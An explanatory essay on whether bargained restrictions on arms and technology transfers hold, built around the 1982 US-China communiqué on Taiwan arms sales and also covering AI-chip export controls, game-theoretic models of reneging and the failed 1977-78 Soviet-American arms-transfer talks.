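# Do Bargained Restrictions on Arms and Technology Transfers Last?

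## What a bargained restriction is and how to tell whether it held

In a joint communiqué with China on 17 August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually (Reagan Library, 1982). China restated its policy of seeking peaceful reunification with Taiwan, and the two governments agreed to strengthen their economic, scientific and technological ties. They still dispute what the US promise requires. Sources expected President Xi Jinping to invoke it in Washington in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Xi expected to press Trump to halt Taiwan arms sales* (2026).

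A bargained restriction is a state's promise to withhold, limit or attach conditions to a transfer in exchange for a concession. The supplier is the state that could make the transfer, and the recipient is the state or firm that would get the weapon or technology. The counterpart is the state that gives the concession, often a rival of the recipient. In 1982 the United States was the supplier, Taiwan the recipient and China the counterpart.

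The concession a counterpart offers in return for a restriction may be unrelated to the weapon. It may lift sanctions, open a market, ship minerals or offer better relations. In 2026, according to AsiaOne's sources, China was offering to help put pressure on Iran in return for a halt to arms for Taiwan.

A restriction is bargained only if it is part of an exchange, and a supplier can hold goods back for a long time without one. President Donald Trump's administration approved an $11 billion arms package for Taiwan in December 2025, the largest ever, but he kept a second package of about $14 billion waiting for months and called it a "very good negotiating chip". As long as he has promised China nothing about the second package, he is only keeping his options open. If he released it, China could accuse him of breaking the 1982 promise, but not of breaking a deal about that package.

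A supplier reneges when it stops keeping its promise while the counterpart still keeps its own. It therefore matters which side stopped first, and the parties may well disagree about that. President Ronald Reagan wrote in 1982 that American restraint depended on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution, which meant that the United States would be free to sell arms if China turned to force. Even an honest deal may have a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer the deal today but know that one of them will later gain by breaking it.

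### Embargoes, supplier groups and arms-control treaties

States refuse many sales without bargaining with anyone. In a unilateral embargo, a government decides for its own reasons that a particular buyer should not have a particular weapon. *New Challenges to Arms Export Control* (Smith and Udis, 2001) gives the example of the United States, which until late 1997 did not permit sales of F-16 fighters to Latin America, with an exception for Venezuela. The US government feared that advanced aircraft would destabilise the region. A government can drop such a policy when its view of the region changes, and no foreign government can complain of losing something it had made concessions to get.

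In a multilateral export-control regime, supplier countries agree on lists of goods to control, and each enforces the lists through its own law. During the Cold War the United States and its allies used one such regime, COCOM, to keep arms and militarily useful technology from communist countries. Later groups cover nuclear goods, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and (in the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996) conventional arms. Some groups add a rule against undercutting, under which a member denies a sale that another member has already refused. Each government limits its own sales in exchange for the others limiting theirs. Smith and Udis compare this to a cartel, because the members share an interest in restricting supply but each has an interest in cheating if it can avoid detection.

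Regimes and bargained restrictions sometimes overlap. The United States promised Russia cooperation in space to encourage it to comply with the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group that dates from 1987. Russia's restraint was therefore a bargained restriction, and its terms were the regime's guidelines.

Unlike an export control, an arms-control treaty limits weapons that the parties themselves own or acquire. Smith and Udis point out that a state that gives up an anti-ballistic missile system saves the cost of building it, whereas a state that gives up an export loses the revenue. They also note that the target of export control is not a willing party to the contract. The target therefore has every reason to look for another supplier. Bargained restrictions share features of both arms control and export control. They often have only two signatories and a fairly definite object,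 which Smith and Udis count among the conditions that make arms control easier. But like export controls, they cost the supplier sales and target an outsider who has not agreed to them.

A state seeking a restriction can sometimes buy the goods itself instead of relying on the supplier's continued restraint. The United States bought 21 MiG-29 fighters from Moldova to keep Iran from acquiring them, after which Moldova no longer had those aircraft to sell. A supplier that only promises restraint has to keep its promise each time the recipient makes a new request.

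### Three forms of the promise

In restrictions like the 1982 communiqué, a supplier promises a rival not to arm a third party. The third party is likely to be the supplier's friend, and the supplier may have obligations to it too. *Taiwan* (Dumbaugh 1998) prints the communiqué together with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, under which the United States "will make available" the arms that Taiwan needs for self-defence. A government that has made promises to both sides can claim that almost any level of sales keeps one of them.

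A promise to a patron not to sell to its rival works differently, because the supplier depends on the patron for money, technology or protection. Smith and Udis report that neutral states outside COCOM broadly followed its controls, though often after American pressure. Pressure alone does not make a bargain, but a benefit offered in return does, such as the space cooperation Russia stood to gain. This kind of promise should be weakest when the supplier no longer wants what the patron provides or when the rival offers more, because the supplier then has less reason to comply.

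The remaining form is a recipient's promise not to pass the technology on. The buyer guarantees how it will use the goods and agrees not to transfer them, and the seller's concession is the delivery itself. The buyer is now the possible supplier, and the original seller is the counterpart. Although the seller makes most of its concession at the start, it keeps some leverage afterwards because many states have trouble using advanced weapons without training and support. That leverage is weaker for goods that work without the maker's help.

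### Export licences, AI chips and model weights

Officials mostly carry out leaders' promises to each other through export licences, which are government permissions to send controlled items abroad. In the national systems that Smith and Udis describe, the government keeps a list of products that need a licence, a list of permitted and forbidden destinations, and criteria for doubtful cases. A company applies, and officials grant the licence, refuse it or grant it with conditions. The government also requires guarantees about the end use, and customs officers stop shipments that lack a licence.

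The obligation can continue after the goods leave the country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports. Under the rule, a foreign data centre that received chips lawfully needs a new licence if it later starts to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

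A government that licenses exports can easily keep a bargain by refusing applications or break it by approving them. The Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would give legislators a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, which could make it harder for a later administration to loosen them. If it passed, it would act as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise difficult or impossible to break. It would also constrain a president who wanted to offer looser chip controls as a concession.

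AI chips are the high-performance processors on which developers train and run AI models, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The United States restricts the chips because large-scale computing power could give a rival models for military and intelligence work. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the development of weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the uses it fears. The same reasoning applies to weights, because a rival that obtained them would not need to train the model. But the two are very different to control, because officials can count chips and rate their performance, while weights are a file, and Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*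 (2026) points out that a developer that publishes them loses control of them. The United States included a control on certain model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How a restriction ends

The end of a restriction is easiest to recognise when a government withdraws openly, because the departing government tells the others. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council drew up joint guidelines on arms transfers in 1991. China stopped cooperating after President George H. W. Bush decided to sell F-16s to Taiwan, and Smith and Udis wrote in 2001 that it had not taken part since.

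A government that prefers not to withdraw can reinterpret the text. The American chip controls are an unusually clear example, although they are unilateral. In October 2023 the United States began to require a licence for advanced chips that went to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Companies commonly took this to cover chips that a Chinese firm would receive, but not chips it would only rent time on. The Bureau of Industry and Security had itself advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. In November 2026, without changing the phrase, the Bureau declared that it had always covered cases where the Chinese firm was the main remote user. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Bureau also told companies in violation to report themselves. The Bureau's reading widened a restriction, but a supplier that wants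 to sell can narrow one in the same way.

Hidden evasion also leaves the agreement's text unchanged. The supplier, or a firm under its jurisdiction, still claims to keep the promise but ships the goods in secret, or a permitted buyer diverts them to a forbidden one. Smith and Udis distinguish what the parties to an agreement know from what they can prove. A counterpart with good intelligence but no proof it can publish may keep honoring its side of the bargain for years. Smith and Udis also distinguish evasion from avoidance, which in ordinary usage means getting around a rule lawfully. Smuggling a chip into China is evasion, while renting the same chip in Malaysia was avoidance, on the reading of the rules that companies relied on.

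A restriction can expire only if it has an end date. After that date the supplier is no longer bound and has not broken its promise, and the parties can either negotiate a new restriction or go without one. The 1982 text gives no date, only a resolution "over a period of time", so neither government can identify a day on which the promise lapsed or the United States fell behind.

Anyone who counted only open withdrawals would find bargained restrictions remarkably durable, since reinterpretation and evasion both leave a promise standing on paper.

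### Four tests of whether a restriction held

For this reason "did it hold?" needs separate answers on the wording, the actual transfers, the years in force and the recipient's capability.

Under the test of wording, a restriction held if the supplier did what the text required. The result depends heavily on the verbs. Outsiders can check a ceiling on sales, at least roughly, but a statement that a government "intends" to reduce sales is almost impossible to violate on any given day. The 1982 communiqué contains both a ceiling and a statement of intent in one sentence.

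Whether a transfer took place is a question of fact, but the facts are hard to collect. A government approves a sale, then the parties sign a contract, and deliveries may follow years later, so the figures for approvals, contracts and deliveries can move in opposite directions. China's reported requests in 2026 covered both new packages and deliveries of arms that Taiwan had already ordered. Under the UN register of arms transfers, states are asked to report seven types of major weapon, from battle tanks to missiles. Those categories leave out much of the retrofit equipment that can substantially upgrade an old tank or aircraft, and Smith and Udis observe that training and maintenance generally escape control as well. A supplier could therefore respect a limit on aircraft and still send better radars for the old ones.

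A restriction's legal start and end dates can be a misleading measure of how long it was in force. The United States published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally removed it in November 2026. The rule formally lasted about twenty-two months, but according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, nobody ever enforced it.

The test of capability is whether the recipient got what the restriction was supposed to deny it. It may have done so by substitution, getting from another supplier or its own industry what the first supplier withheld. Smith and Udis argue that restrictions encourage this by making it more attractive for a state to build its own arms industry, develop unconventional weapons or buy through irregular channels. But a state can also possess a weapon without being able to use it effectively. In the Falklands War,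 Argentina could not adjust its air tactics quickly enough to get its bomb fuses right for the height of attack, though it was able to destroy a British warship with an Exocet missile.

Rented chips show how far the answers can diverge. Companies in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, and The Standard cites a statement by Nvidia, the main maker, that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero. The restriction therefore held for direct sales, at least by Nvidia's figures. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of such chips as operators there built data centres to supply computing power to China. Chinese firms got a good part of the capability without owning the hardware, and they appeared to be within the wording of the restriction until the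 Bureau announced its wider reading in November 2026. Rented capability is easier to lose, however. The new rule gave data centres that already served such customers 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, whereas the United States has no comparable way to recall a chip already in a Chinese data centre.

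## Why states break promises to withhold arms

A supplier that promises to withhold a weapon gives up a sale now for a concession that mostly arrives later. If it sells anyway, it can usually benefit from both the sale and the concession until the counterpart notices and responds. Whether the supplier keeps its promise should therefore depend on how the gains from selling compare with the concessions it would eventually lose. A small repeated game makes this comparison exact.

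### The promise as a repeated game

Suppose the supplier receives a concession worth b each year as long as it keeps its promise. Selling would bring total gains worth s a year, including the buyer's goodwill. If the supplier sells, the concession stops one year later and never returns. The supplier values a benefit next year at d times the same benefit today, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient supplier.

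Keeping the promise for good is worth b + d·b + d²·b and so on, which adds up to b/(1 − d). Breaking it brings one last concession plus a stream of sales, worth b + s/(1 − d) in total. Keeping is at least as good as breaking when

d·b ≥ s

In words, next year's concession, at its value today, must be worth at least one year's sales.

| Case | b | s | d | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Supplier's choice |
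|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 100 | 70 | Keeps the promise |
| More valuable sale | 10 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 105 | Breaks it |
| Leader who may lose office | 10 | 6 | 0.54 | 21.7 | 23.0 | Breaks it |

In the first case, the sale has become more valuable, perhaps because a richer buyer has come along or the recipient's neighbourhood has become more dangerous. The concession has not changed and the counterpart has done nothing wrong. In the second case, an insecure leader has only a 60 percent chance of still being in office next year and cares about nothing after leaving office. The discount factor therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is too low for this leader to keep a bargain that suited a secure one.

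In theory, a slightly larger concession would prevent both breaches. Raising it from 10 to 10.6 would keep the supplier with the more valuable sale to its promise, and 11.2 would do the same for the insecure leader. But the counterpart may not believe that the sale has become more attractive, since any supplier would like to claim so. It also won't concede more than the restriction is worth to it. If the counterpart can foresee at signing that the temptation to break the promise will eventually exceed any concession it would make, it may refuse the deal altogether, a difficulty known as the commitment problem.

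Now suppose that a breach also costs the supplier a one-off amount R, because other governments trust its next promise less. The condition becomes

d·b ≥ s − (1 − d)R

With the more valuable sale, an R of 5, equal to half a year's concession, is enough for the state to keep its promise. A moderate concern for reputation can therefore preserve a deal that is already close to balanced.

Reputation has far more work to do when the counterpart pays in full at the start. Say it hands over the whole 100 on the day of signing. The supplier then has the money whether or not it sells, b drops out of the comparison, and only R holds the promise. The supplier keeps its word if R ≥ s/(1 − d), which is 60 in the starting case. Many real concessions fall in between. A government can reimpose sanctions it has lifted, with some trouble, but it cannot take back minerals it has already shipped. (The game also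 assumes that the supplier can sell again every year. A transfer that happens once and that nobody can reverse, such as handing over model weights, needs a one-off version.)

The counterpart's threat to stop its concession must also be credible. In the game, the counterpart never restores the concession after a breach, but real governments often reconcile, particularly when stopping the concession hurts them too. If the counterpart withheld the concession for only one year before restoring the bargain, the supplier in the starting case would do better to sell until the bargain resumed. Withholding the concession for two years would deter the supplier.

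### Getting caught

Whether a state keeps its promise also depends largely on how soon the counterpart discovers a breach. If discovery takes n years instead of one, the condition becomes dⁿ·b ≥ s. In the starting case, the state benefits from a breach only if it stays hidden for at least five years. Secrecy can therefore undo a bargain that would hold if shipments were visible.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds a detection lag into a more general model. Two states carry out an agreement, and either can cheat for a time Δ before the other notices, after which both stop cooperating for good. A state abides by the agreement if

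r·Δ ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)]

Here r is the rate at which the state discounts the future, so a high r means the same as a low d. The state gains a per year while it cheats unnoticed, loses c per year once cooperation has collapsed, and receives z per year under the agreement. If, for illustration, a is 2, c is 1 and r is 0.1, a state that gets half the benefits (z = 0.5) will comply as long as the other side would discover cheating within about 6.9 years. A state that gets only a fifth of them (z = 0.2) will comply only if discovery would take no more than about 5.1 years. Lopsided agreements need better monitoring because the state with the smaller share has less to lose. A counterpart that drives a very hard bargain over arms sales may therefore find the supplier cheating sooner.

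Fearon also argues that governments have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect no agreement to be enforceable. They may sign something vague for political purposes, or nothing at all. Precise agreements that took years to negotiate should come mostly from cases where both sides thought they could detect and punish cheating. High compliance with these agreements is therefore weak evidence of how governments would behave under the promises they avoided making.

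A state may have good reasons to refuse better monitoring, even though it seems the natural way to prevent broken promises. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models one state that might arm in secret and another that might attack or build up its own forces in response. A deal lets both avoid an arms race or a war, and the value of avoiding these limits how large a reward the worried state can offer for compliance. The deal holds if the reward, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what the inspected state could gain by arming secretly. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but they can also reveal where the inspected state is weak or which targets to bomb. If inspectors must see a great deal to be sure of compliance, they may learn so much that the worried state prefers to break the deal and exploit what it knows, in which case no level of inspection works.

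Coe and Vaynman support the argument with three histories that together cover almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the construction of large warships, which the parties could check through espionage. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

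These agreements cover a state's own weapons. When a state promises to restrict transfers instead, much of the evidence of a breach lies on the recipient's territory. The recipient would have to open its bases to confirm that it had been denied the weapons it wanted, perhaps to inspectors from the rival it wanted them against. Restrictions on aircraft and ships should therefore be easier to maintain than restrictions on components, software or technical advice, which the other side can hardly observe from outside the country.

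### What a sale is worth to the supplier

Revenue is the obvious part of s, but it may not be the main part in the American case. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, ask why great powers give some states a defence treaty, some of them weapons, and others both. They argue that the choice depends on how far the patron shares security interests with the client, and on whether the client could deter its main enemy, and defeat it if deterrence failed. They use primary documents to trace American decisions on Taiwan and Israel, and find only weak support for explanations based on domestic politics or commerce. Both explanations are plausible for such controversial cases, so these were fairly demanding tests of their argument. However, two American partnerships cannot show how much revenue matters to suppliers that badly need it.

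If a supplier's view of the threat drives its arms sales, the state that bargained for restrictions can undermine the promise it obtained. When a supplier makes such a promise to a rival, that rival is often the enemy the recipient fears. If the rival builds up its forces, the recipient needs more help and the supplier has more reason to provide it, even if the rival sees its build-up as unrelated to the deal.

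Arms can also stand in for an alliance. A treaty requires little of the patron at signing but a great deal later if it must either fight or break its word, whereas a weapons transfer shows commitment through what the patron spends at the start. In 2015 the United States' thirty-two treaty allies received only 2 percent of its foreign military financing, while five partners without treaties received over 90 percent. The United States also kept sending weapons to Pakistan and Taiwan after its alliances with them ended. A patron that has withdrawn its treaty would find it hard to withdraw the weapons as well, since they are much of its remaining support.

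Yarhi-Milo and colleagues add that regular arrangements commit a patron more strongly than single shipments. The patron may promise certain weapons within a certain time, or guarantee that the client can always defend itself. Such arrangements create expectations and are harder to reverse. A supplier with a standing commitment to the recipient damages one reputation if it sells and another if it refuses. The net reputational loss that protects its promise to the rival, R in the game, could therefore be close to zero or even negative.

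Spindel (2018), in *Beyond Military Power*, argues that a refusal can do so much damage because states use weapons transfers to show friends and enemies how close they are to the recipient. Observers judge each transfer against what they expected. A transfer that meets expectations confirms the relationship, a better or larger one upgrades it, and a poorer one sends a negative signal. Spindel examines American transfers to India and Pakistan, Egypt and Israel, and China and Taiwan between the 1950s and 1970s, and also uses statistical and network analyses.

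If this argument is right, a supplier loses goodwill by withholding arms mainly when it departs from a habit. Stopping an annual delivery looks like abandonment, while continuing not to sell fighters to a country that never received them does little harm. Spindel sorts weapons by military usefulness and by prestige, which do not always go together. Tanker aircraft are useful but lack glamour, whereas an American diplomat in 1963 dismissed the F-104 fighter as a "glamour object". A supplier that has promised restraint could presumably send plenty of useful equipment without much protest, while a handful of famous jets would provoke the state it made the promise to, however little they changed the military balance.

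Buyers can also send signals by publicly courting another supplier. When Turkey announced in 2013 that it would buy a Chinese missile defence system, its NATO allies responded with a burst of high-level talks, although Turkey had paid nothing and never completed the purchase. A recipient that learns of a restriction can press its patron to loosen it in the same way.

### New leaders

The insecure leader in the table breaks the promise before leaving office. A successor may be a greater threat to the promise, because the successor never made it and may value the sale and the concession differently. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025) reviews research that links new leaders to departures from alliances and other treaties, changes in voting at the United Nations, and new trading partners. The effects are strongest when the new leader relies on different supporters, and in countries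 that are not democracies.

Mehrl's own test uses data on arms orders from 1950 to 2022. Each observation pairs a buyer with a country from which it had ordered major weapons in the preceding few years. Mehrl expected a new leader in the buying country to make existing suppliers wary and so reduce the chance of a new order. Mehrl found no consistent sign of this across many versions of the analysis, even when a whole ruling coalition fell or the buyer was a highly personalised dictatorship. In the one main estimate that narrowly reached statistical significance, a change of coalition lowered the probability of an order by 1.5 percent, which Mehrl regards as negligible.

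This evidence concerns buyers' leaders, not suppliers', so it does not refute the worry about successors. It does suggest that supply relationships are sturdy, since they survive upheavals that often end alliances. A supplier that promises restraint has to interrupt one of these relationships and keep it interrupted.

The design also shows why there is so little evidence on the promises themselves. Mehrl takes arms orders from the register of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which records major weapons that states order and deliver. The register does not include sales that a government quietly refuses, or the reasons for refusing. To measure how often suppliers keep promises of restraint, a researcher would need a list of the promises, the concessions made in return and the requests that the supplier turned down. None of the studies discussed here contains such a list.

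### "If we don't sell it, someone else will"

Officials who oppose withholding arms often argue that the buyer will go elsewhere. In the game, the buyer's switch to another supplier lowers b more than it raises s. If the other supplier delivers an equivalent, the counterpart gains nothing from the restriction and will eventually stop compensating the original supplier for it. The original supplier has meanwhile lost the sale and possibly the customer.

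The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) questions how easily buyers can switch. A new fighter needs new spare parts, training and maintenance, and it may not work with the equipment a country already owns. The buyer may depend on the old supplier for money as well as weapons, and it still needs that supplier's support for its existing fleet. Small arms are easy to replace because many countries make them, but very few make advanced fighters. A narrow suspension also gives the buyer less reason to leave than a full embargo does.

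The Stimson Center also points to an inconsistency in the usual case for selling arms. American officials say that arms sales give the United States influence over buyers, but also that a buyer would switch to another supplier at the first refusal. If buyers could switch so easily, the sales would bring little influence. And if arms sales have given the United States such unreliable influence, it is odd to assume that a rival supplier would get much more.

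Its two cases support part of this. When the United States suspended supplies to Pakistan, Pakistan imported more weapons from China, but during the Cold War these were mostly simpler ones, and its imports from the Soviet Union stayed negligible. Turkey lost its place in the F-35 fighter programme because it bought Russian S-400 air defence systems. It then refrained from activating the S-400s and kept asking Washington for F-16s. Over a longer period, however, the old saying looks more accurate. China now offers Pakistan increasingly modern aircraft, including one that the two countries produce together. The American embargo on Turkey from 1975 to 1978 prompted Turkey to invest in its own arms industry, and the share of its equipment that it buys abroad has since fallen from 70 to 30 percent. A restriction on an advanced weapon can evidently be effective for years before the buyer finds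 or builds a substitute. Two countries with deep ties to the United States are a small sample, and the Stimson Center calls for larger studies.

These cases, like most of the research, concern leverage over the buyer. The supplier withholds weapons to change the buyer's own behaviour, and no rival has given anything in return. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, tested how well such leverage works with data over time for nine states in long-running Cold War rivalries. For some of them, arms shipments were associated with a more aggressive foreign policy, but less strongly when the state depended on one or a few suppliers. Realistic changes in dependence shifted the level of conflict by 5 to 25 percent of its average. A supplier thus gains some restraint from a dependent client, but risks losing it if it drives the client to seek more suppliers.

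*The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, looks at the same relationship from the client's side. Clients respond to a cut-off by giving in, bargaining, enduring it or diversifying their suppliers. Their choice depends on whether another source can supply the weapons and whether they believe the patron really cares about their security. The study uses primary sources from six supplier countries to trace several interruptions of supply to Iraq (1958–1982) and Pakistan (1947–1981), and finds patterns that fit this theory.

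Withholding arms from a client under a deal with its enemy should produce a worse mix of responses than withholding them over the client's own conduct. In the latter case, the client can change its conduct and get the weapons back, but a client that loses them under a deal has no demand it can meet. The deal is also strong evidence that its patron is unreliable. The client therefore has good reason to diversify if another supplier is available. Otherwise, it can only endure the loss or try to make the deal collapse.

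### The Soviet-American talks of 1977 and 1978

One way to prevent substitution is to include the other supplier in the bargain. The Carter administration tried this with the Soviet Union, which agreed to open formal talks in Washington in December 1977. According to NZPA's *New talks on arms*, a news agency report from the time, American officials believed that the United States and other Western countries would find restraint difficult without a Soviet-American understanding. Each superpower would have limited its own sales to the Third World in exchange for limits on the other's.

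Over four rounds, the delegations agreed on some principles and terms but never reached an accord, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Transfers and Trade Carter and reagan*. The State Department had predicted "concrete results" from the round in Mexico City. But after ten days there, on 15 December 1978, the two sides agreed only to meet again in Helsinki and set no date, NZPA's *Arms-limit talks sag* reported.

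The leaders discussed the failure when they met in June 1979, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records both versions. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said that the talks had gone well until the Americans proposed to discuss limits region by region. He said they named regions that interested the United States, refused to discuss the ones that the Soviet side named, and then walked out. The Soviet side had wanted to cover American transfers to the Middle East and Asia, including China. Carter replied that the talks should start with less controversial areas, not places where either country was deeply involved, such as South Korea and Japan on one side and Vietnam and Ethiopia on the other. Gromyko's account is partisan, but the two accounts agree that the delegations had quarrelled over which buyers to include.

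The bargaining phase of Fearon's model fits this quarrel well. Before states can enforce an agreement they must choose one, and they rank the possible agreements differently. Each may hold out in the hope that the other concedes. Patience helps states enforce an agreement but makes it harder to reach one, because better terms are more worth waiting for if both sides expect them to last. In one of Fearon's examples, a state gains 20 percent more from the better deal than from the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10 percent a year. Even in the least efficient outcome of the game, they reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives about 39 percent. By the same logic, a temporary restriction should be easier to agree on than a permanent one, although each side also has less future cooperation to lose by cheating.

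The result depends partly on an assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that when states can offer any compromise in between, theory gives no clear prediction about delay. The historical studies Fearon cites often find negotiators stuck over who should give way, and seldom over fears of cheating. But many of these studies concern trade and finance, and they tend to start from cases where negotiations were already serious and fear of cheating should be weakest. In their exchanges about the arms sales talks, neither superpower accused the other of planning to cheat.

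An unrelated dispute then prevented the talks from resuming. The leaders agreed in June 1979 that their representatives would meet promptly, and the heads of delegation were due to meet on 25 September. The State Department cancelled because it thought a meeting inappropriate during the dispute over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. In an October note, translated in the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the Soviet Government* (1979), Moscow complained that Washington had cancelled without explanation and asked what the Americans now wanted from negotiations they had begun. In December 1985, two members of Congress introduced legislation to invite new discussions, and the Los Angeles Times' *Limiting Arms Sales to Third World* was still urging the superpowers to resume the earlier talks.

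### Promises to deliver

Suppliers break promises to deliver weapons as well as promises to withhold them. In 1990 the United States stopped delivery of F-16 fighters that Pakistan had begun paying for. A 1985 law allowed American military aid and sales to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device, and President George H. W. Bush could no longer do so. The United States did not agree to compensate Pakistan for the undelivered aircraft until 1998. In 2011 France contracted to build two Mistral-class helicopter carriers for Russia. It suspended delivery after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and in 2015 it cancelled the contract, returned Russia's payments and sold the ships to Egypt.

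Both buyers had paid at least part of the price in advance, which left them in the same weak position as a state that makes its concession at the start of a deal. The seller's duty to refund them gave them some protection. Buyers can write a contract that requires the seller to return part of what it gained, but a government can rarely demand back a diplomatic concession. France also reduced its loss by finding another customer for the ships.

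Each breach hurt the supplier's reputation with some states more than others. France's allies had pressed it to cancel the sale to Russia, so breaking its word improved its standing with them. The Pakistani case gave other buyers reason to doubt American deliveries, but it also showed that Washington would refuse weapons to a partner when American law required it. That might encourage a rival considering whether to make concessions in return for American restraint.

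## The 1982 United States promise to China on arms for Taiwan

The United States and China opened diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979 without agreeing on whether American arms sales to Taiwan would continue. *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today* (Feldman, 2007) reports that President Jimmy Carter's administration had insisted it could not avoid limited sales, given the mood in Congress. China went ahead anyway, planning to return to the issue later. That April, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which promised Taiwan the arms it needs for self-defence. Under the Act, the president and Congress choose those arms "based solely upon their judgment of the needs of Taiwan", which leaves little room to consider China's objections. American law therefore already bound any president who negotiated with China over these sales.

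### What each government wanted

By 1981 China was demanding that the United States commit to ending arms sales to Taiwan. It suggested that it would otherwise downgrade its diplomatic presence in Washington (Kastner, Reed and Chen 2013, *Mostly Bark, Little Bite?*). President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to keep its relationship with China, which was useful against the Soviet Union, without abandoning Taiwan.

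American officials disagreed about how much to promise China. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, gave the president a memo claiming that Carter's administration had already promised China a "date certain" for the end of arms sales to Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2012) reported that James Lilley, who represented Washington in Taipei in 1982, searched the archives and found no such promise, and that Carter denied making one. In February 1982 a newspaper in Taiwan reported that Haig had also suggested that sales could stay below the level of Carter's last year if China followed a peaceful policy. After Taiwan asked for clarification, Reagan wrote to his national security adviser, "We keep our promises to Taiwan—period", according to the Global Taiwan Institute.

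Even so, some officials were still considering a promise to stop. In China Business Intelligence, a former American official recalls carrying a typed sentence to the US embassy in Beijing in about June 1982. Under this draft, the United States would "gradually diminish and ultimately cease" its arms sales to Taiwan. The official had overseen these sales and did not see how the government could lawfully end them.

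Reagan sent his own offer to China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, in July. Under Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger explained it to Lilley in a cable of 10 July, which the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei, has published. Reagan would accept a ceiling on sales and speak of a gradual reduction, but he would not agree to Deng's request to end sales within a fixed period. Eagleburger warned that China might refuse the offer and downgrade relations.

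China accepted, but it is hard to identify what it gave in return. It accepted no limit on its own forces, and in the communiqué it restated a policy of "striving for" peaceful reunification that it had announced in 1979 and developed in a nine-point proposal in 1981. Its real concession was to drop its demand for an end date, at least for the time being, and let relations develop. In the repeated game of the previous section, this benefit arrived year by year, so China could in principle withdraw it if the United States broke its promise. But by withdrawing it, China would also have lost American trade, technology and support against the Soviet Union.

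### Paragraph 6, clause by clause

The American promise is one long sentence in paragraph 6 of the communique, reproduced in the American Institute in Taiwan's *U.S.-PRC Joint Communique (1982)* (1982). The US government first states that it "does not seek to carry out a long-term policy of arms ...". This describes an aim but sets no limit, so a government could sell weapons for decades and still maintain that it had never sought such a policy and had only responded each time to Taiwan's needs. In the June draft, the United States would have declared outright that selling arms to Taiwan was not its long-term policy.

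The next part of the sentence sets a ceiling, and it is the only part in which the United States promises what it "will" do. Its sales will not exceed, in quality or quantity, the level of "recent years" since 1979. This limit is specific enough that the United States could violate it, but the two governments left out most of what an auditor would need to check compliance. They did not choose a base year, or decide whether to count weapons or dollars and whether to adjust the dollars for inflation. They also provided no way to compare the quality of weapons as older models go out of production.

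The United States also "intends" to reduce its arms sales gradually. In the July offer it had only expected a reduction, so China gained a little in the final month of talks. The reduction is to lead "over a period of time, to a final resolution", which the text does not define. Eagleburger had told Lilley that the United States was not accepting an end to sales even as an ultimate objective. China could read "final resolution" as the end of sales, while the United States could read it as a peaceful settlement between Beijing and Taipei that made the sales unnecessary.

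In paragraph 7, both governments promise to "make every effort" to create the conditions for a settlement. China therefore accepted some responsibility for making the reduction possible, although the text does not specify what China had to do.

Paragraph 6 opens with "Having in mind the foregoing statements of both sides", which refers back to China's policy of seeking peaceful reunification. The later American argument depends heavily on this phrase. The drafters could have written "as long as China maintains this policy", but they did not. The phrase shows that the American promise rested on certain expectations about China, but it does not specify what happens if China does not meet them.

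### What Reagan told his own officials and Taiwan

Reagan supplied the missing condition the same day in a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, who had replaced Haig that summer, and the secretary of defence (Reagan 1982, *Arms Sales to Taiwan*). He wrote that American willingness to reduce sales was "conditioned absolutely" on China's continued commitment to a peaceful solution. He also directed that the quality and quantity of the arms should depend entirely on the threat from China, so that Taiwan's defences would stay as strong relative to China's as before.

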